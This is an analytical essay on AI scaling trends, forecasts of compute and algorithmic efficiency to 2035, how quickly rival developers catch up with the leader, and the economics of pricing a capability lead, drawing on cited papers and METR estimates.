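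In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and other researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year. They measured ability on a common scale like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so their estimate includes gains that show up in test results but not in loss.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organisation, gives a much higher figure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes each level of ability that models reached between 2023 and 2025 and draws a line through the models that successively reached it with the least compute. The slopes imply that efficiency improves 16-fold to 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training. Critics replied that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used so much compute to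 make up for inefficient methods that almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. The figure describes how quickly the compute needed to match an existing ability falls, and multiplying it by the growth in compute to forecast the frontier would be a mistake.

Patel and Han's experiment gives the lowest figure. In runs of up to $10^{19}$ operations, six years of better data were worth 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of better designs were worth 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, as adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If we multiply them, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

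Several things could explain the gap. Patel and Han left out post-training, and their largest runs used about a ten-millionth of the compute of a leading model. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. Patel and Han think the main value of better designs was to make very large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits, which their experiment can't measure. The experiment may also overstate the value of data for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text.

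Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent growth in capability fits slow growth in compute better than fast growth. If compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, efficiency would account for 41% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Even sixfold efficiency gains would account for only 53%. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share of algorithms at perhaps 60% to 80%. To reach 60%, efficiency would have to improve 11-fold a year if compute grew fivefold. If compute grew 2.3-fold, the rate suggested by Anthropic's disclosure, efficiency would have to improve only 3.5-fold, which is close to the standard estimate of threefold.

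Past efficiency gains don't guarantee future ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a large part of them to the Transformer, which replaced an older design around 2017 and 2018, and notes that the 2022 correction to the balance of model size and text fixed a mistake. Developers can't make that correction again. But Nesov thinks that new pretraining methods in 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in compute, so developers were still finding improvements.

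Efficiency also depends on compute, because researchers need chips to test ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and conclude that METR's time horizon should grow in proportion to compute growth. If so, a slowdown in compute growth would slow AI progress both directly and by slowing research. Their model assumes that AI researchers cannot keep improving the software without more chips. Kaplan emphasizes algorithms but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

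### Limits that companies might choose

Developers or governments could also choose to slow progress. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Such a wait would reduce the rate of new generations by 25% to 33% if they would otherwise be six months apart, or by 14% to 20% if they would be a year apart. The effect would be smaller if companies used the wait to run experiments and build data centres. Anthropic has already delayed one pretraining run to January 2027. Nesov expects that run to produce a model larger than Fable.

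Pachocki proposes that developers stop at agreed levels of loss until monitoring has improved. These pauses would have no fixed length and could hold developers back for much longer. Kaplan also wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but would use other measures alongside loss, because loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead restrict the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies label capability research as something else, and they ignore activities that use little compute. If compute is growing fivefold a year, a one-time halving sets a company back about five months, plus any delay from lost research. To slow progress permanently,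 the rule would have to restrain compute growth every year.

Outsiders would also need to know how companies use their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its compute and how much research AI performs. But backslashN points out that agreements that monitor only the largest clusters could miss an important project if a frontier model takes fewer than $10^{26}$ operations.

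### Three paths to 2035

All three paths assume that the largest training run at the end of 2026 takes $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. On the fast path, compute and efficiency grow at the highest mainstream estimates until 2030. On the slowing path, compute grows at the yearly rate in Nesov's projections, then only as fast as chips improve. On the stalled path, investment runs out, efficiency improves at Patel and Han's rate, and compute and efficiency stop growing after 2030. When compute growth slows, efficiency growth slows in proportion, as in Whitfill and colleagues' work.

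The starting point for the time horizon is METR's figure of 27 hours. Horizons doubled every seven months while compute grew fivefold a year, so horizons grew roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.74.

| | Fast | Slowing | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in compute, to 2030 / after | 5× / 2× | 2.8× / 1.4× | 1.5× / none |
| Yearly growth in efficiency, to 2030 / after | 6× / 2.2× | 3× / 1.4× | 1.9× / none |
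| Largest run in 2035 (operations) | $6 \times 10^{30}$ | $10^{29}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ |
| Growth in effective compute | 1.3 billion× | 140,000× | 66× |
| Share of today's reducible loss remaining | 2% | 12% | 47% |
| Text wanted, relative to 200 trillion tokens | 80× | 10× | 1.2× |
| 50% time horizon | 20 working years | 1 working year | 2 working weeks |

The loss figures use the corrected Chinchilla fit, which assumes plentiful new text. That assumption is nearly true on the stalled path but badly wrong on the fast one, where a sparse model would need 80 times the available text. Repeating text can't fill a gap that large, so the fast path depends on video or synthetic data working well. It also requires about 65 gigawatts for a single run in 2035, if chips keep improving at the rate Nesov expects. That is four times the top of the range that Bengio and colleagues give for 2030.

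The time horizons are even less certain. If the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, rather than seven, reflects what a fivefold increase in compute now brings, the slowing path leads to a time horizon of more than 50 working years instead of one. If part of the recent speed came from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, the lower figure is closer to the truth. AI that speeds up AI research could also break the assumed link between compute and efficiency, which would make the slowing and stalled paths too pessimistic.

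The slowing path fits the published limits best. A stall before 2030 would require companies to abandon much of what they have already contracted to buy, and the fast path needs power and data that nobody has shown how to supply. But AI could still change a lot as growth in inputs slows. In the OECD's scenario of continued rapid progress, which appears in Bengio and colleagues' report, AI performs many month-long professional tasks by 2030. On the slowing path, a model would complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by 2029. Most of the improvement would come early, and the reducible loss would fall to 22% of today's level by the end of 2030, then take another five years to reach 12%.

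## If scaling continues, how quickly can others catch up with the leader?

Scaling laws hold for any developer that can pay for the computing power, so continued scaling doesn't by itself keep the leader ahead. The value of a lead depends on how long rivals take to match each new model, and on whether that delay is growing. Economists and legal scholars have disagreed since 2023 about whether one developer will dominate AI or many will reproduce each advance within months.

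### The case for fast following

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that followers can keep up with the leader. Capability rises slowly with compute, so a developer that uses much less compute than the leader can still train a model that is nearly as good. The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls, halving every eight months according to an Epoch AI estimate they cite. They conclude that a developer can cheaply match the world's best model about six months after its release, which leaves the leader only a short time to charge monopoly prices. They expect this to continue for as long as capability follows a power law, so they think lasting scaling laws help followers.

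Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which was far better than the original GPT-4 and only slightly behind OpenAI's best model of the time. DeepSeek reported a training cost of just over $5 million and let anyone download the model. Critics objected that this figure left out the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now train a similar model for about what DeepSeek paid.

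Falling costs alone don't let a follower catch up in six months, though. If costs halve every eight months, a model that cost $1 billion still costs about $590 million to match half a year later. At that rate, cutting the cost to a twentieth would take almost three years. DeepSeek did it 21 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so costs halved about every five months. Even at that pace, matching a six-month-old model costs more than 40% of the original price.

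A follower can catch up cheaply only by settling for a somewhat worse model. Suppose it spends a tenth as much as the leader and trains its model six months later. Better methods make its budget go 1.7 times as far, which gives it about a sixth of the leader's effective compute. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, its reducible loss is 37% higher than the leader's. The argument that followers can catch up cheaply therefore depends on buyers regarding such a model as nearly as good, and we can't determine from the loss whether they would.

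### The case for natural monopoly

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two could:

$$C(Q_1 + Q_2) < C(Q_1) + C(Q_2)$$

Here $C(Q)$ is the cost of supplying a quantity $Q$. Markets often have this property when companies have high fixed costs but spend little on each extra customer, as railways do. A developer likewise pays for training once and then spends little to answer each question.

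In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that such costs keep new companies out. Few start-ups can raise the money to train a large model. Good data is expensive too, because developers have to clean and label it and sometimes pay for licences. Websites that used to let anyone copy their text have also begun to restrict access or charge for it. Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that each kind of application may support only a few large models. They find even more concentration among suppliers of chips and cloud computing, but Goldstein and Salib set those suppliers aside to look only at models.

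Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, focus on how quickly the fixed costs grow. Spending on compute for leading models has roughly tripled each year, so a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. But the market is also growing, and they consider it unclear whether the market or the costs will grow faster. If staying at the frontier costs each developer $F$ a year, and customers together pay $M$ a year more than it costs to serve them, the market can support at most $M/F$ developers. If $F$ triples each year while $M$ doubles, that limit falls by a third each year.

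Goldstein and Salib answer that the fixed costs are small compared with the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, while analysts expected OpenAI to take in more than $13 billion in 2025. But a single training run is only part of the cost of staying in front. In Anthropic's half-year figures, compute for research and future models equals about 60% of revenue. If staying at the frontier costs that much, the market must keep growing quickly to support several leaders.

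The two sides are closer on customer data. Some earlier writers feared that AI would develop like social media, where more users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts still more users. Goldstein and Salib point out that reinforcement learning depends on well-designed problems and reliable grading, and that user data is nearly irrelevant to both. Korinek and Vipra agree that user data isn't the main source of improvement, and add that one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. Competitors still face a barrier in training environments, which are expensive to build and easy to keep secret.

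So far, events have favoured the fast-following side. In September 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of other models, Vipra and Korinek (2023) wrote in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. By the time they revised the paper in November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. The revised paper describes fierce competition and treats concentration as a future risk. Sitaraman also acknowledges, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, that DeepSeek matched or outperformed the American giants with a fraction of their resources.

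But GPT-4 was a fixed target, so sixteen developers can all pass it while the best of them stays just as far ahead of the rest.

The length of the delay also matters for policy. Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to regulate before the leading companies entrench themselves. Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now, because a few months of high profits reward the company that advanced the frontier, and competition from followers then ends those profits. That argument is much weaker if the leader keeps its advantage for several years.

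### Calculating the delay

Suppose a rival always has $1/r$ of the leader's effective compute, and both grow by a factor of $g$ each year. The rival matches the model that the leader had $\tau$ years ago when

$$\frac{C g^{t}}{r} = C g^{\,t-\tau} \quad\text{so}\quad \tau = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

The delay depends only on the ratio between the two developers and how fast both are moving, not on how good the models already are. The table gives the delay in months.

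| Leader's advantage in effective compute | Growth of 3× a year | 6× a year | 12× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 3× | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 10× | 25 | 15 | 11 |
| 30× | 37 | 23 | 16 |
| 100× | 50 | 31 | 22 |

To stay six months behind the leader, a follower needs 29% of the leader's effective compute if that compute grows 12-fold a year, and 58% if it grows threefold. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget can reach those shares only if it has better methods or can borrow from the leader's work.

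Slower progress makes a given advantage in compute last longer. On the slowing path to 2035, effective compute grows about 8.4-fold a year until 2030 and about twofold a year after that. A tenfold advantage would put the leader 13 months ahead before 2030 and about 41 months ahead afterwards. Fast following therefore works best while scaling is fast. However, a slowdown also gives rivals time to build data centres as large as the leader's, which would shrink the advantage.

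The gap in loss behaves differently from the delay. If the reducible loss falls as compute to the power $-\gamma$, then

$$L_{\text{follower}} - L_{\text{leader}} = k\,C^{-\gamma}\left(r^{\gamma} - 1\right)$$

where $C$ is the leader's effective compute and $k$ is a constant. With $\gamma = 0.178$ and a tenfold advantage, the gap is about half of the leader's own reducible loss, and it shrinks along with that loss. It falls by 36% a year if compute grows 12-fold, and by 18% if compute grows threefold. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, a tenfold advantage is worth 0.07 nats when the leader has $10^{24}$ operations and 0.02 nats when it has $10^{27}$.

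The gap between the models grows on other measures, so a smaller gap in loss doesn't make them interchangeable. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a follower 11 months behind a leader with a 27-hour horizon would have a horizon of about 3 hours. After another year at the same pace, the horizons would be roughly 270 and 32 hours. The gap in hours would have grown tenfold while the gap in loss shrank by a third. A customer whose tasks take two hours might not notice either change, but only the leader's model would have a reasonable chance of completing a month-long project.

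### Measured delays

We can estimate actual delays from the LMSYS leaderboard, on which people compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. The ratings work as in chess. If one model is $\Delta$ points above another, its chance of winning a comparison is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

In the November 2024 ratings that Korinek and Vipra report, OpenAI's best model scored 1340. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 1186, so OpenAI had gained nearly nine points a month. Google's best model trailed OpenAI's by 37 points, Anthropic's by 54, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 by 73. At OpenAI's pace, those gaps equal about four, six and eight months of progress. Several Chinese developers, including Qwen and Zhipu AI, also ranked close to the leaders.

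These estimates may be too short. A 37-point gap means people preferred OpenAI's answer only 55% of the time, but many everyday requests are too easy to reveal which model is stronger. The six-month estimate that Goldstein and Salib give for open-weight models comes from a magazine article published the same month, so both estimates are now two years old.

More recent growth rates suggest that open-weight models have since fallen further behind. Ivanov estimates that the best of them gained 13.3 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index after reasoning models appeared, while the overall frontier gained about 16.6. If both rates are right, the delay grows by about 2.4 months every year, though Ivanov's uncertainty range for open models allows for one to four months. The delay also varies from release to release. DeepSeek's V3, for example, came out a month after the ratings above and was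 only slightly behind OpenAI's best model.

### How knowledge reaches followers

A follower doesn't have to rediscover everything the leader learned. Patel and Han found a yearly efficiency gain of roughly 1.9-fold that came entirely from published designs and public datasets, so any follower could have had it. If the leaders' methods become three times as efficient each year, a follower that relies only on public methods would fall behind in efficiency by a further factor of 1.6 each year. This comparison is rough because the public gains come from tiny training runs.

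Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most leading AI companies shared their findings about model design quite freely. Korinek and Vipra write that competition ended this practice and made it harder for new companies to catch up. They suggest that governments could require companies to disclose research results. Anthropic showed how much companies value secrecy when it said it had redacted METR's assessment to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

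People also carry knowledge between companies, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. A new developer often has to hire from the leaders. Korinek and Vipra point out that it must pay a premium to do so, partly because researchers prefer workplaces with plenty of computing power and strong colleagues. Staff also move from start-ups to the largest companies. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its founders, alongside a licensing deal worth $650 million.

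A follower can also use distillation, which means sending the leader's model many problems, keeping the good answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. This is especially useful for problems that the follower's model almost never solves, because it can learn from a worked solution when it couldn't learn from reinforcement learning. The leader can make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning or blocking suspicious accounts. Distillation is better for closing a gap than for overtaking, since the follower is learning from a model that the leader has already released.

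### Forces that widen a lead

The catch-up formula assumes that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one, which is often untrue. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which a sparse model design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ operations but four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. A university or small start-up training at the smaller scale would gain very little, even if it copied the design exactly.

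A close rival would lose less. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and the previous year's methods would have needed $10^{26}$ to match it, so the new methods multiply effective compute by 3.3. At $10^{25}$ operations, they multiply it by only 2.5. A rival with the same methods and a third of the compute would then have a quarter of the leader's effective compute. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, the rival's delay would be 6.7 months, compared with 5.3 if the methods helped equally at both scales.

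In the worst case for a rival, every efficiency gain comes from larger scale, so waiting for better methods doesn't help. The rival matches the leader's current model only when it has as much physical compute as the leader has now. Suppose physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 2.4-fold, or 12-fold in total. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute then needs $\ln 10/\ln 5$ years, or 17 months, instead of the 11 months it would need if the efficiency gains applied at any scale. If Patel and Han are right that better designs mattered mainly for very large runs, the actual time is somewhere between the two.

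The United States uses export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls can be effective because the supply chain depends on so few companies. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

If controls cut a follower's compute from a tenth of the leader's to a thirtieth, they add about five months to its delay at 12-fold annual growth and a full year at threefold growth. Controls that slow the follower's growth lengthen the delay every year, by two months if the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the follower's grows eightfold.

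These figures assume that the controls work and that nothing else changes. Developers can get around a ban on chip sales by renting chips abroad, unless the rules cover renting too. China has responded by building up its own chip industry, partly through a state-backed fund of $47.5 billion, though Korinek and Vipra judged in 2024 that it still had trouble closing the technological gap. DeepSeek trained V3 despite the controls, so a chip shortage doesn't rule out following the leader quickly. But a shortage affects experiments and serving customers as well as the final training run, and a low price for one run doesn't show how much computing the research behind it took.

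Leaders may also be further ahead than their released models suggest. Judging by the loss curves, OpenAI's best released model was more than two months behind its internal one in November 2026, and Anthropic's was a little over three months behind. A rival that matched the released models would still be two or three months behind, and it can't distil a model it can't access. The leader can also use its internal model for its own research.

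### AI that speeds up its owner's research

Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which a developer with better internal models improves its next model faster, and so pulls further ahead. They consider this possible as long as progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. In 2024 this was mainly a theoretical concern, but there is now some evidence for it.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration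 to AI, which would mean that AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, and that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

When METR included models from other developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. This uncertainty matters because a lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than its followers do. If every developer doubled its pace, followers would reach the leader's current level in half as many months.

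In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers for progress to double. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises only with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore suggests a roughly tenfold increase in labour, with great uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

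Kwa (2026) derives a lower bound from the amount of code Anthropic merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion.

The same square root limits how much a tenfold gain in labour widens a lead. Suppose that compute and better methods used to contribute equally to progress. A leader whose AI multiplies research labour by nine improves its methods three times as fast, and its overall progress doubles. A follower whose AI multiplies labour by only four improves its methods twice as fast, and its overall progress rises by half. The follower therefore moves at three quarters of the leader's speed with less than half the leader's gain in labour. Each year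 it falls further behind by what used to be half a year of progress, which takes it four months to cover at its new pace. Followers can probably get much of this help from AI too, since they can also use the leader's released models, as far as the terms of use allow.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that the loop can become explosive. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, because further progress takes increasing resources. Naam still expects very rapid progress and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

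A simple model shows what this means for a lead. If each month of progress makes possible a further $k$ months, which in turn make possible $k^2$ months, and so on, the total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

The loop sustains itself only if $k$ reaches 1. Naam estimates $k$ at 0.1 to 0.2, which would stretch a six-month lead to about seven months. METR published its assessment more than a month after Naam wrote. The AI-driven part of its estimate, a pace 1.7 times as fast, corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.4 and would stretch the same lead to ten months. This suggests a stronger loop than Naam estimated, though still one well short of sustaining itself.

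As AI improves, $k$ may rise, which would make it harder for followers to catch up. Mowshowitz stresses that METR found no clear bottleneck, and says that by naive extrapolation, AI that can improve itself without human help is less than a year away. If $k$ approached 1, even a small head start could grow into a lead that nobody could close.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies a further constraint, which is the time needed to develop each new generation of AI. Growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if this time shrinks rapidly from one generation to the next. Developers can update a model's post-training quickly, but the largest pretraining runs probably take three to four months. As long as new generations depend on such runs, the leader can't get far ahead of its rivals within weeks, however much AI helps its researchers.

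## How does a capability lead become pricing power?

A developer six months ahead of its rivals still has to get customers to pay for that lead, and how much they will pay depends on their best alternative.

If two companies have equally good models and each spends $2 on computing to complete a task, neither can charge $5 for long, because the other could take all of its customers by charging $4.90. They will keep undercutting each other until both charge about $2. Their training spending doesn't change this, because that money is gone whether or not they win the next customer. Goldstein and Salib give the example of two ping-pong ball factories, each able to supply the whole world. Competition would force both to sell at the cost of making one more ball, and neither would recover the cost of its plant.

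### Charging for a better model

A company with a better model can charge more, up to the point where customers would rather have the cheaper one. They stay with the leader as long as

$$p_L - p_F \le v_L - v_F$$

Here $p_L$ and $p_F$ are the prices of the leader and the best follower, and $v_L$ and $v_F$ are what each model's work is worth to the buyer. If followers compete on price, $p_F$ falls to the cost of serving, and $v_L - v_F$ is the largest frontier premium the leader can charge. If the better model costs more to run, the extra cost comes out of the premium. Buyers can also do without AI, so the leader's price can't exceed $v_L$.

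Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2013), in *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?*, survey a theory of growth built on this idea. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025), it earned Aghion and Howitt half of that year's economics prize. Products climb a quality ladder on which each innovation is $\gamma$ times as productive as the last. If the leader can produce something for $c$, its rival needs $\gamma c$. The leader charges just under $\gamma c$, takes the whole market and keeps this share of its revenue as profit:

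$$\pi = 1 - \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

A leader that is 25% more productive keeps 20% of its revenue as profit. If it could get two or three such steps ahead, it would keep 36% or 49%, so each further step adds less. Companies on the same step make no profit unless they collude.

For AI models, $\gamma$ is easy to interpret when failures do little damage and are easy to spot. A model that succeeds 90% of the time completes 12.5% more jobs per attempt than one that succeeds 80% of the time, so its owner can charge 12.5% more per attempt. If both models cost the same to run, the owner can keep 11% of the revenue as profit. When failures do more damage, the premium can be much larger.

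### Rivals and capacity

Buyers also differ in how much they will pay for quality, which can leave room for a second company to make a profit. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) models a market where richer buyers pay more for a better product. Suppose the richest buyers have three times the income of the poorest and the leader's product is 10% better. The leader then gets five sixths of the buyers at about four and a half times the follower's price. The follower also profits, and both companies earn more if the leader improves further. If their products were equally good, neither would make a profit.

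A third company eliminates these profits. When three or more companies can choose any quality up to a common maximum, at least two choose the maximum and no company makes a profit. A third company that expects this and has to pay to enter will stay out. But AI has no fixed maximum, and developers reach each level at different times. A leader can therefore charge a premium until a follower catches up, however many followers it has. Having more followers mainly shortens that period. If each has a 5% chance of catching up in any month, a single follower takes 20 months on average, while the first of four takes about five.

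The leader also needs enough chips to serve the customers it attracts. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, derive a price with three parts:

$$p = c_0 + \frac{\kappa}{1 - Q/\bar{Q}} + \frac{1}{1 - s}$$

The first part, $c_0$, is the basic cost of serving. The second is a congestion premium that depends on the company's sales $Q$, its capacity $\bar{Q}$ and a constant $\kappa$. It is $2\kappa$ at half capacity, $10\kappa$ at 90% and $50\kappa$ at 98%. The third is a markup that grows with the company's market share $s$. Even equally capable companies can charge this markup, because the model assumes that buyers have personal preferences. Goldstein and Salib similarly note that some users find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and that one AI model may be better at code and another at mathematics.

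High prices can come from a shortage of data centre capacity, so they don't prove that a company has a lead. If every data centre is full, no company can serve the customers that a price cut would attract, so even identical models sell for more than the basic cost of serving them. A shortage can also hold back a company that does have a lead, because the buyers that company has to turn away go to its rivals.

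### What a better success rate is worth

Consider a task that is worth $100 if a model does it properly. A failure produces nothing and costs $50 to repair. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average value of an attempt in dollars is

$$100p - 50(1 - p) = 150p - 50$$

Each percentage point of success is therefore worth $1.50. A model that succeeds 90% of the time is worth $85 a task and one that succeeds 80% of the time is worth $70, so the leader can charge up to $15 more. Once the two models reach 99% and 98%, the leader can charge at most $1.50 more. The better model makes half as many mistakes in both cases, but the maximum premium is 90% smaller in the second.

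A small gain in reliability can be worth far more on long tasks, because it compounds with each step. If a single mistake ruins a 200-step task, a model that is 99% reliable at each step finishes about 13% of its attempts, and one that is 99.5% reliable finishes about 37%. At $1.50 a percentage point, that difference would be worth about $35.

The stronger model's owner can charge at most $5 an attempt, even though the model is worth $35 more than the weaker one. The weaker model loses its user $30 per attempt on average, so the user's real alternative is to do without AI, and compared with that the stronger model is worth only $5. If the long task is worth $10,000 and a failure costs $500, both models are worth using, and the premium for the stronger one can reach about $2,450 an attempt.

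Halving the error rate at each step has almost the same effect as halving the number of steps. So if the success rate is $y$ after the improvement, it was about $y^2$ before, and the gain is about $y - y^2$. The gain is largest when success rises from 25% to 50%. It is small when the better model still fails nearly every time or the weaker model already succeeds nearly every time. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

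| Mistakes per step | 10-step task | 200-step task | 2,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.5% | 4.7 | 23.3 | under 0.01 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 0.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| 0.01% to 0.005% | 0.05 | 1.0 | 8.6 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to defend further spending on scaling. The longest task that a model completes half the time has $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps, where $p$ is now its reliability per step. That is 69 steps at 99% and 138 at 99.5%. If buyers pay for the length of the work a model can do, gains that look small on short tests can have large commercial value.

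Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could carry out a simple plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then named one word after another and had the model keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. This supports the claim that scale can be valuable even where short tests show no difference, though adding up numbers is far simpler than most paid work.

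The calculation assumes that every step carries the same independent risk of failure and that models never correct a mistake. The first assumption is a fairly good approximation. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fits the results on the tasks METR then used for its time horizons. But the risk can rise during a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long tasks to 44% in the last third, and that models rarely recovered from an error. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, though reasoning models largely avoided this.

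*Beyond pass@1* (2026) finds that mistakes at different steps are correlated and concludes that long tasks fail much more often than the simple formula implies. That conclusion follows if one mistake raises the risk of the next, which increases the average mistake rate. If mistakes cluster in a few bad attempts but the average rate stays the same, more of the other attempts will be free of mistakes.

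Pricing depends more on whether someone can check the work along the way. Suppose a buyer divides the 200-step task into 20 blocks of ten steps, checks each block and repeats any that fail. The weaker model then needs about 22 blocks on average and the stronger one about 21. The difference in success almost disappears, so the leader can charge extra only for saving about 5% of the computing and checking. Long tasks therefore support a large premium only where intermediate checks are expensive or impossible.

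Buyers also have to be able to tell which model is better. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, advises companies to test every candidate model on a fixed set of their own tasks before buying, because few can currently judge this well. A company needs to try each model on about 200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 80% success, by the usual statistical standard. To detect the difference between 99% and 98%, it needs about 2,300. So as models approach perfection, the leader's advantage becomes less valuable and harder to detect.

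### Are models becoming good enough?

These examples explain much of a dispute from the summer of 2026. In July, Ball expected the value to come from exceptional performance, but in August Moore saw diminishing returns on many tasks.

The arithmetic supports Moore for any fixed short task. *Frontier AI Labs*, an investor's essay from mid-2025, similarly argued that cheaper models, which could already summarise and translate, would take over more and more uses, leaving developers with pricing power only on their best models. In Watkins's example of a hospital group, software that drafts notes from a patient's visit will soon be available to every competitor, but appeals against complex insurance denials and support for difficult diagnoses still need the newest models.

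Ball's view fits tasks that are long and hard to check, and contests, where a buyer has to do better than an opponent rather than reach a fixed standard. In a lawsuit over $10 million, raising the chance of winning from 50% to 51% is worth $100,000, however good both sides already are. If the other side buys the same model, the advantage disappears, but a side that went back to a worse model would then be at a disadvantage. Demand for the best model in such markets has no obvious limit.

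A model can be good enough for one job and far from good enough for another, and the dispute is about which jobs will account for most spending. If each new generation halves the mistakes per step while buyers keep giving models the same tasks, the premium eventually halves with each generation. If buyers double the length of the tasks instead, the difference in success rates stays the same. METR's recent measurements show time horizons growing about tenfold a year, so buyers would have to hand over tasks ten times as long each year to keep that difference the same. Few organisations can change how they divide up work that fast. Total premiums can still grow if buyers only partly keep up, since longer tasks are worth more and buyers may hand over more of them.

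Zhang and Zhang assume that economic returns increase even as technical returns diminish. In their model, a company that doubles both compute and data adds about 2.5 times as much to its stock of capability each year. They justify this by arguing that models become much more valuable when they cross thresholds such as learning to reason. The figure is an input to their simulations, so the results can't show that Ball is right.

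### When a lead pays for itself

Even a large premium may not last long enough to pay for the lead. A lead is worth gaining only if

$$m\,T > F$$

where $m$ is the extra profit it brings each month, $T$ is the number of months it lasts and $F$ is what it cost. Only spending beyond what the company would have needed to remain a follower belongs in $F$. The table gives the break-even monthly profit for two such costs, and the number of tasks the leader would have to sell at the two premiums from the example, ignoring any difference in running costs.

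| Months ahead | Monthly profit needed, $1 billion lead | Monthly profit needed, $10 billion lead | Tasks a month at $15, $10 billion lead | Tasks a month at $1.50, $10 billion lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $333 million | $3.3 billion | 222 million | 2.2 billion |
| 6 | $167 million | $1.7 billion | 111 million | 1.1 billion |
| 12 | $83 million | $833 million | 56 million | 556 million |
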